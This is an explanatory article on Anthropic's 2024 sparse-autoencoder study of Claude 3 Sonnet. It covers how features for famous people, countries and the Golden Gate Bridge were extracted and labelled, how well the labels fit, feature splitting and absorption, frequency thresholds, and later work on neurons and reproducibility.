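# Features for famous people, places and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

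## How Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one, computing long lists of numbers along the way. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them directly. In May 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how such models work internally, published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), an attempt to break these numbers into more readable parts. The team extracted millions of "features" from the model. Features are directions in the model's internal activity, and many of them match one recognisable concept. One feature is active on mentions of the physicist Richard Feynman, and separate features are active on Rwanda, the Golden Gate Bridge, and secrecy or discreetness.

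*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) had already applied the method to a toy model with a single layer and 512 neurons, but it was unclear whether it would work on much larger models. The team tested this on Sonnet, using the fine-tuned version that Anthropic's customers were using at the time rather than the raw pretrained model. Some plots in the Sonnet paper have no units because Anthropic kept the model's size secret.

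### Why look for directions

A language model is a stack of layers. The residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, runs through the stack. The layers also contain neurons, units that each output a single number. Researchers looked for neurons that each represent one concept, such as "Rwanda", but mostly found "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the 2023 toy model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

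Two hypotheses suggest where the concepts might be instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in a space with *D* dimensions, where the model's activity, a list of *D* numbers, is a point. The further the activity extends along the Rwanda direction, the more strongly Rwanda is present. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can also have more of these directions than dimensions. Only *D* directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but a large space has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other slightly, but the interference is tolerable because most concepts are absent most of the time. Few sentences involve Rwanda, for example, and fewer involve both Rwanda and Feynman. This rarity also makes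 it possible to recover the concepts. A short list of numbers normally doesn't determine a much longer list of how strongly each concept is present, but it can if nearly all the entries in the longer list are zero.

Neither hypothesis is settled. Templeton and colleagues called the theory useful but not well tested, and a recent experiment counts against its simple version. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a list of numbers added to a model's activity to change its output) that produced four different tasks at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, increasing the strength should have produced more of the same task. Hewitt accepts that methods built on directions often work, and recommends testing each intervention on its own merits. That advice applies to Sonnet too, because Anthropic's experimenters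 often clamped features (held them at a chosen value) at several times their normal maximum.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few active features in a very large set. The team did not give it a list of concepts to look for. Its input **x** is the residual stream at one token, halfway through the model, rescaled so its average squared length equals the residual stream's dimension, *D*.

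An encoder first computes one number for every feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

For each feature *i*, the encoder multiplies the activity, entry by entry, with a learned pattern, adds up the products, and adds a learned offset. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. A feature whose pattern matches the activity poorly therefore has a value of exactly zero, meaning it is inactive.

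A decoder then rebuilds the activity from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here *F* is the number of features, **c** is a learned baseline that stays the same for every token, and each **d** is one feature's direction, given by its column of decoder weights. The sum starts from the baseline and adds each active feature's direction, scaled by how active the feature is. For example, if only two features were active at a token, one for Feynman at 6 and one for lectures at 2, the rebuilt activity would be the baseline plus 6 times the Feynman direction plus 2 times the lecture direction.

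Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \Big( |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big) \Big)$$

The upright bars stand for length, so the first term is the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity. Using more features gives a better copy but increases the penalty. The constant λ, which the team set to 5, determines how much the penalty counts relative to the first term. The average is over all the training tokens.

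The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because training could otherwise shrink every *f* and lengthen every column to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. For the same reason, the paper defines a feature's "activation" as *f* multiplied by the length of its column.

The team chose the middle of the model because it expected to find abstract concepts there, after the early layers have processed the raw words. Working on the residual stream also took less compute than working on the neurons, because the residual stream has fewer values. And a concept computed across several layers should be easier to find in the residual stream, where the outputs of all the earlier layers add up.

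### Three dictionaries

Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same point in the model. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
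| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary thus has far fewer than 32 times as many alive features as the smallest. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share of dead features. The test for dead features can't distinguish a useless feature from one whose concept appears less than once in 10 million tokens. The number of alive features predicts how rare a concept can be and still get a feature.

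In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the 34M dictionary is less than one feature in 100,000. Using only those active features, the decoder accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model.

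The team had no ground truth for judging a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a proxy, having noticed that dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain readable features. The loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, as the computing budget grew, and the team used this trend to decide how long to train the 34M dictionary. The trend doesn't establish that the features are the units Sonnet itself uses to compute, and Templeton and colleagues concede in the abstract that they had no rigorous way to check.

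Each feature's label gives its dictionary, then its number within that dictionary. The Richard Feynman feature, for example, is 4M/850812. The feature numbers are arbitrary, and a concept that appears in two dictionaries has a different number in each. The famous people the paper displays come from the 4M dictionary, the countries from 34M, and secrecy (1M/268551) from 1M, the smallest.

The training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images and no dialogue in the "Human" and "Assistant" format that people normally use with the model. So when a feature responds to a photograph, or changes what Sonnet writes in a chat, it does so on a kind of input that was not used to find it.

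### How a feature gets its description

A new feature is only a direction and a number, so to find out what it might stand for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active. The paper's examples come from the top 20 passages for each feature, drawn from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. If all the passages mention Margaret Thatcher, researchers name the feature "Margaret Thatcher".

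Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a Claude model writes most of the descriptions. The procedure dates from the 2023 work. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 2 a set of 49 examples per feature:

- ten from the top of the feature's activation range,
- two from each of 12 lower bands,
- five chosen at random,
- ten in which the tokens that activate the feature most appear in other contexts.

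Claude then wrote a short explanation of the feature. In a fresh session, using only that explanation, it predicted how active the feature would be on 60 new examples. Features scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real values. For Sonnet's features, Anthropic used newer models for these steps. It used Claude 3 Opus when comparing features with neurons, and Sonnet itself when searching for missing concepts.

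The score measures how predictable a feature is from a sentence of English, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of their toy model with randomly shuffled weights, so the copy had learned nothing. The median feature from this copy scored higher than the median feature from the real model. Many of the copy's features responded only to one particular token, which made them very easy to describe and predict. Only altering a feature can show whether the model uses it for anything.

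### Features compared with neurons

The dictionaries would have been of little use if their features only duplicated individual neurons. This was possible because the residual stream receives the output of every neuron in the earlier layers, so a "Rwanda feature" might just reflect a single Rwanda neuron. To check, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for some of the features and found almost no resemblance in content.

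To compare how easy neurons and features were to understand, the team also read through 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then described 100 of each and predicted their activations, and the features scored significantly better on average. This agreed with the toy model, where a human rater who didn't know which were neurons and which were features had given the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater had no idea what it represented.

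The correlation result has held up better than the low opinion of neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. In an audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that a neuron's responses often look unrelated because the neuron has built on what it first detected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on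 what counts as a single job.

In Goodfire's more measured technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialist blocks of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also reports that some neurons really are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features.

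A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those counts cover every layer, so they can't be compared directly with the 300 features that describe one point in Sonnet. But a person can't read an explanation of one token that has 286,000 parts, however clear each part is. As of late November 2026, no outside group had tested the 90% figure.

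Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Most of the older work examined which texts activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated if one looks only at when the neuron is active, and an automated description of its activity did not mention John. Across their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

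These measurements come from open models, so they don't overturn the 2024 comparison inside Sonnet, but they do weaken the argument that researchers need a dictionary because neurons are unreadable. The case for using a dictionary on the residual stream is stronger, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the contributions of many neurons add up in the same list of numbers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression far more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the same model can have readable neurons and useful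 residual-stream dictionaries.

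## What makes the person and place features respond

Templeton and colleagues display six features for famous people: Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein, the aviator Amelia Earhart and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. They also display features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. The paper prints five short excerpts for each feature.

### Names, descriptions and context

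The team describes the person features as active on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context. The printed excerpts give little support for this, because 28 of the 30 contain the person's name. One exception is an excerpt for the Thatcher feature, in which the writer remembers "watching her enter Downing St". The other is for the Earhart feature and mentions "her attempt to circumnavigate the globe in 1937". Both excerpts come from longer passages that may have given the name earlier, so the features might be tracking who a passage is about, which is less impressive than identifying someone from a description alone.

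The excerpts are better evidence that the features don't depend on one spelling. Lincoln appears as "Abe" and as lowercase "lincoln", Thatcher as "Baroness Thatcher", and Feynman once as "Feynmann". All five excerpts for Rosalind Franklin are about the chemist, including one that uses only her surname, which she shares with Benjamin Franklin.

All 20 country excerpts contain the country's name or a word formed from it, such as "belgian" or "Icelanders". Most also include typical facts about the country:

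- Rwanda: coltan exports and its ruler, Paul Kagame
- Canada: universal healthcare and politeness
- Belgium: two languages, waffles and 500 days without a government
- Iceland: an equal-pay law and the first elected female president

Templeton and colleagues report that these features are strongly active only on references to their own country, and that many respond to descriptions of the country as well as its name.

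One mention of a place usually activates several features. The most active feature in the 34M dictionary on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was the one for that bridge. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

### Other languages and photographs

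To test the Golden Gate Bridge feature in other languages, the team took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in parentheses, since the feature could have responded to that instead. In each of the six sentences, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. This is a strong result for one feature, but the test used only one sentence per language, and each sentence defined the bridge.

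The bridge feature is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Some features were strongly active on many images regardless of what they showed, so the team discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers, and then one for landmarks and nature trails.

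When Anthropic announced the research, it claimed more broadly that features for entities such as San Francisco and Rosalind Franklin respond to images of the entity and to its name or description in many languages. The announcement shows only one example, the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper adds images for three more features, which cover brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. For the six people and four countries, the published excerpts are all English text. The broader claim may well be true, since nothing about the bridge suggests it is a special case, but the published examples don't establish it.

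### How well the labels fit

A feature's specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. To measure it, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's label with text that activated the feature, and give a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
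| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. The four were the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the three others with published images. The researchers chose them because their meanings were easy to state, and warned that the four features were not representative. They did not test any of the person or country features this way.

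The features' strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and weaker activations fitted less well. The bridge feature was weakly active on similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions. The transit feature was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Sonnet might use activation strength to represent confidence that a concept is present, or a feature might be strongest for central examples and weaker for related ones. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

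Critics objected that naming a feature after its strongest examples is misleading, because most of its activations are weak. They pointed out that the bridge feature's median activation falls in the range where Opus scored the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The paper's displays make this easy to miss because they show the top passages and samples from evenly spaced activation levels, which heavily overrepresent the rare strong activations.

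According to the paper, the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for a single feature, because at 5% of its maximum activation it adds only a twentieth of what it adds at the maximum. The team had also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction of the model's activity much less accurate.

But reconstructing the model's activity accurately is different from affecting its output, and many small contributions can add up. How strongly a feature is active is also a poor guide to how much it matters compared with other features. In the paper's test with a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair name for what the feature represents when it is strongly active,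 but most of its activations above zero are not mentions of the bridge.

### The map around San Francisco

Each feature has a direction, so researchers can measure how close two features are by the angle between them. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{|\mathbf{d}_i|\,|\mathbf{d}_j|}$$

The value is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away, and those for tourist destinations on other continents, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region, were further still. The announcement also lists neighbours that aren't places, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team,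 the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. The autoencoder was given no geographic data, so this arrangement must come from Sonnet's own activity. The evidence comes from reading labels in a few chosen neighbourhoods, and the team claims only that distance roughly matches relatedness.

The map also shows feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. The 1M dictionary has one "San Francisco" feature, which splits into two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. Larger dictionaries can also add new subjects. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood that has no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

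Splitting makes it harder to speak of a single feature for a city. The number of San Francisco features depends on the size of the dictionary Anthropic chose to train, and someone who monitors one of the eleven could miss text that activates only the other ten.

### When a feature misses its concept

Sensitivity is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. The excerpts all come from text where the feature was active, so they can't show the cases it missed. Templeton and colleagues mostly did not measure sensitivity because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. A feature might also represent something narrower than its label, and would then stay inactive on some text chosen to match the label. Templeton and colleagues offered the six Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and left further measurement to future work.

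Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) later found a systematic reason for misses, which they named "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature can be inactive on exactly those examples that have a more specific feature of their own. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example with places. India is in Asia, so a mention of India should activate features for both. But a dictionary may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India".

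The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the Asia direction **a** and the India direction **i** both have length 1 and are at right angles, and a mention of India contains one unit of each. Using the loss that Anthropic used for Sonnet, and leaving out the constant λ, the penalties are:

$$\text{two features: } |\mathbf{a}| + |\mathbf{i}| = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{one combined feature: } |\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{i}| = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

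Separate Asia and India features would reconstruct the activity perfectly, and so would a single combined feature, but the combined feature has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore adds the Asia direction to the India feature and makes the Asia feature inactive on India.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this in a toy setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the general feature was no longer active when the specific one was present.

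They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature appeared to represent words that start with "S", but it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead. The second feature's direction matched "starts with S" about a fifth as well as the first feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "S" component from the "short" feature eliminated that feature's effect on the model's spelling answer.

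Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

Absorption is closely related to splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats it as a split in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". Absorption can also affect features for people's names. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that would not activate on "Lily" if another feature specialised in that name. The problem remains unsolved. *HiPACE* (September 2026) calls absorption a recurring failure, but it uses the word for a different outcome, in which a dictionary keeps the general feature at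 the expense of the specific ones.

Chanin and colleagues did not test Sonnet, but absorption probably occurs there too, because Sonnet's dictionaries used the same kind of penalty, and places and people fall naturally into hierarchies. It doesn't happen every time. On "The Golden Gate Bridge", the general landmark feature was active alongside the specific one.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the problem of generating unbiased text by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without any description of the feature, and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

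The team applied this to a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain these misses. Human judges, who didn't know which passages were which, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

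Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of autoencoder that the team tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Sonnet's largest dictionary is far wider than any of these, so its features may be even less sensitive.

The 6% figure may not apply to features for individual people. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and only if shortened passages still activated them. These two conditions excluded 79% of the sampled features. A feature for Amelia Earhart would probably activate too rarely to qualify.

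### Features for whether a name is familiar

The Feynman feature indicates who a passage is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found more general features, which indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing at all. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

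For each feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

$$s^{\text{known}} = p^{\text{known}} - p^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here *p* is the share of known or unknown entities on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every known entity and no unknown one. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for an "unknown entity" feature. To find features that work for all four types of entity, the team compared features by their lowest score across the types and picked the one with the highest. The best features were in the middle layers, the region Anthropic studied in Sonnet.

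The "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", an invented city called Anthon and "20 Angry Men".

These features also affect what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but on average reduced refusals only slightly. For comparison, they also tested ten randomly chosen features.

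The "unknown" feature works at least partly by interfering with recall. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, normally collect facts from the entity's name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. The effects on refusals were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. The division into known and unknown entities is approximate, because a model can correctly guess a fact about someone without having learned anything about them.

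## How often a concept is mentioned and whether it gets a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the 34M dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. This gap led the team to investigate what determines whether a concept gets a feature.

### Searching for one concept among millions of features

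The team searched for each concept in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Sonnet write a description of each.
3. A person read the five descriptions and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

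The team illustrated their cutoff with Feynman. The description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would barely pass with "especially" in place of "such as". They report that most cases were much clearer.

The 60% is a rough estimate. The search misses a borough if its feature is only the sixth most active, or if Sonnet describes the feature badly. It may also count too many boroughs, because a feature only has to match part of the concept, so a feature for one market could presumably count for the whole borough.

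### The frequency study

To see how concepts with features differ from those without, the team studied four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each category had 100 to 200 concepts, ranging from very common to very rare. The team preferred single-word names with few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the autoencoder's training data.

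The study did not cover people or countries. People would be awkward to count this way, since "Amelia Earhart" is two words and "Franklin" could be any of several people. The results were similar across the four categories, so they probably extend to people, but nobody has checked this for Sonnet.

Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had features, and elements that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. If *p* is a concept's frequency in mentions per token, and *A* is the number of alive features in the dictionary, the finding is approximately:

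$$\text{chance that the concept has a feature} \approx g(p \times A)$$

Here *g* is a single S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of *p* × *A*. It reaches 50% when *p* is slightly below 1/*A*. The three dictionaries have separate curves when plotted against *p* alone, but multiplying each dictionary's frequencies by its own *A* makes the curves nearly coincide.

The table applies this to each dictionary, and to two imaginary places that appear once per 50 million tokens and once per billion.

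| Dictionary | Alive features | A concept has a 50% chance at about | *p* × *A*, once per 50 million | *p* × *A*, once per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1.0 million tokens | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens | 0.24 | 0.012 |

Neither place reaches the threshold in any of the three dictionaries. A dictionary would need about 50 million alive features for the first place to reach it, roughly four times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the 34M dictionary, it would need about 140 million features in total. For the second place, it would need about a billion alive features, or nearly 3 billion in total at the same rate.

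Training would also need more text. Templeton and colleagues suggest assuming that a concept must appear some fixed number of times, *k*, in the training text before an autoencoder learns a feature for it. A concept that appears once every *N* tokens then requires *k* × *N* tokens of text. The first place needs about 4 times as much text as a concept at the 34M dictionary's threshold, and the second needs about 83 times as much. Computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise about 17-fold for the first place and 7,000-fold for the second. These figures may be too low, because the share of dead features rose with each larger dictionary.

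The thresholds are approximate. The team searched for each name with a space on both sides, which produces false hits for words like "lead", which is both a metal and a verb, and misses names followed by a comma or full stop. The number of alive features is also uncertain, because the test for dead features can miss rare concepts. A concept that appears once per 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from the test's sample.

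### Why the threshold depends on dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, a regularity found in word counts and many other collections. Under this law, the *n*th most common item appears about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. Suppose a dictionary gave one feature to each of the *A* most common concepts. The rarest concept with a feature would have rank *A*, and its frequency would be:

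$$p_A \approx \frac{c}{A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_A \times A \approx c$$

The constant *c* is the frequency of the most common concept, and it doesn't depend on dictionary size. This would explain why the three curves coincide after rescaling. It also means that the millionth feature would represent a concept ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. Zipf's law alone doesn't explain why the constant is close to 1. Real dictionaries also don't give each concept exactly one feature; San Francisco, for example, has eleven.

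The training loss gives a reason for favouring common concepts. In the earlier example of India and Asia, one combined feature had a smaller penalty than two separate ones. That reduction applies every time India appears, so a dedicated feature for a common concept reduces the total penalty more than one for a rare concept. If the number of features is limited, training lowers the loss most by using them for common concepts.

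Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) produced this preference with artificial data in *Position*, a paper on whether autoencoders find the same features each time. They created 800 true features in ten groups of equal size, made some groups more common than others according to Zipf's law, and trained a dictionary with room for only 80 features. The number of features a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. The dictionary also recovered the common groups more accurately. Their autoencoder used a TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and has no sparsity penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause of the preference.

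### Whether the limit is in Sonnet or in the dictionary

A rare concept might lack a feature because Sonnet learned little about it, or because it appeared too rarely in the autoencoder's training text. The frequency study can't distinguish between these explanations because that text was very similar to Sonnet's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other.

The missing features for London boroughs are more likely due to the dictionary than to Sonnet. Sonnet's knowledge of a place also doesn't require a dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The dictionary's reconstruction of Sonnet's activity could then contain the information even if the search found no feature for the city.

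Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the model fixed and changing the autoencoder's training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) introduces "specialized" autoencoders, trained on text from one narrow subject so that they learn its rare concepts without needing billions of features. Sonnet's frequency rule suggests that a dictionary with about 100,000 alive features might be enough to include a village that appears once per billion tokens in general text but once per 100,000 in writing about its county. A feature found this way must reflect something the model had already learned, but researchers have to know which subject to look in.

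Frequency also affects the model itself. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the open models OLMo and GPT-J, whose training text is public. For each of 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, they tested whether one linear formula could approximate how the model gets from the subject to the answer. A good formula lets researchers change the model's answer by editing its internal activity, for example from trumpet to guitar as Miles Davis's instrument. They scored each formula by the share of such edits that worked.

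The scores correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer had appeared together in training, but at only 0.66 with how often the subject had appeared at all. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo's. The team tested the OLMo models at several points in training and found that the number of appearances mattered, regardless of when they occurred.

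Some features could be missing because Sonnet represents those concepts weakly. But a thousand appearances in the 2 trillion tokens used to train the larger OLMo model is one per 2 billion tokens, far rarer than the 34M dictionary's threshold of one per 12 million. The comparison is loose, because a name appears more often than any particular pair that includes it, and a formula for a kind of fact differs from a feature for a person. Even so, Sonnet could represent many things that its dictionaries missed.

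### Whether larger dictionaries add concepts or only divide them

A larger dictionary's feature for a rarer city may capture information that the smaller dictionary lacked, or it may repackage information that the smaller one already had. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the model's activity. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried new information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now counting it twice.

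They tried this on eight dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and on two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to carry new information. The earthquake features in Sonnet's two larger dictionaries seem to be of this kind.

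Some of the other features were combinations of several features from the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. The larger dictionary is sparser but adds no information about colours or shapes.

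A feature for a famous person can also be a combination of more general features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, which split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A dictionary too small for an Einstein feature might therefore represent much of the same information with those general features, just as two features could specify New York City.

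The completeness figures would count both new features and recombinations, because the human judge in the Sonnet study checked only whether a description named the concept. A dictionary large enough to have a feature for every borough might contain little more information about London than the 34M dictionary does. Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives a single correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task.

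### Whether another training run would find the same features

Templeton and colleagues report one training run for each dictionary size. An autoencoder starts from random values, and different starting values can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their starting values shared just 30% of their features.

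Rare features are the least repeatable. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and paired each feature with its best match in another run. They then grouped the pairs by how often the features were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
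| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
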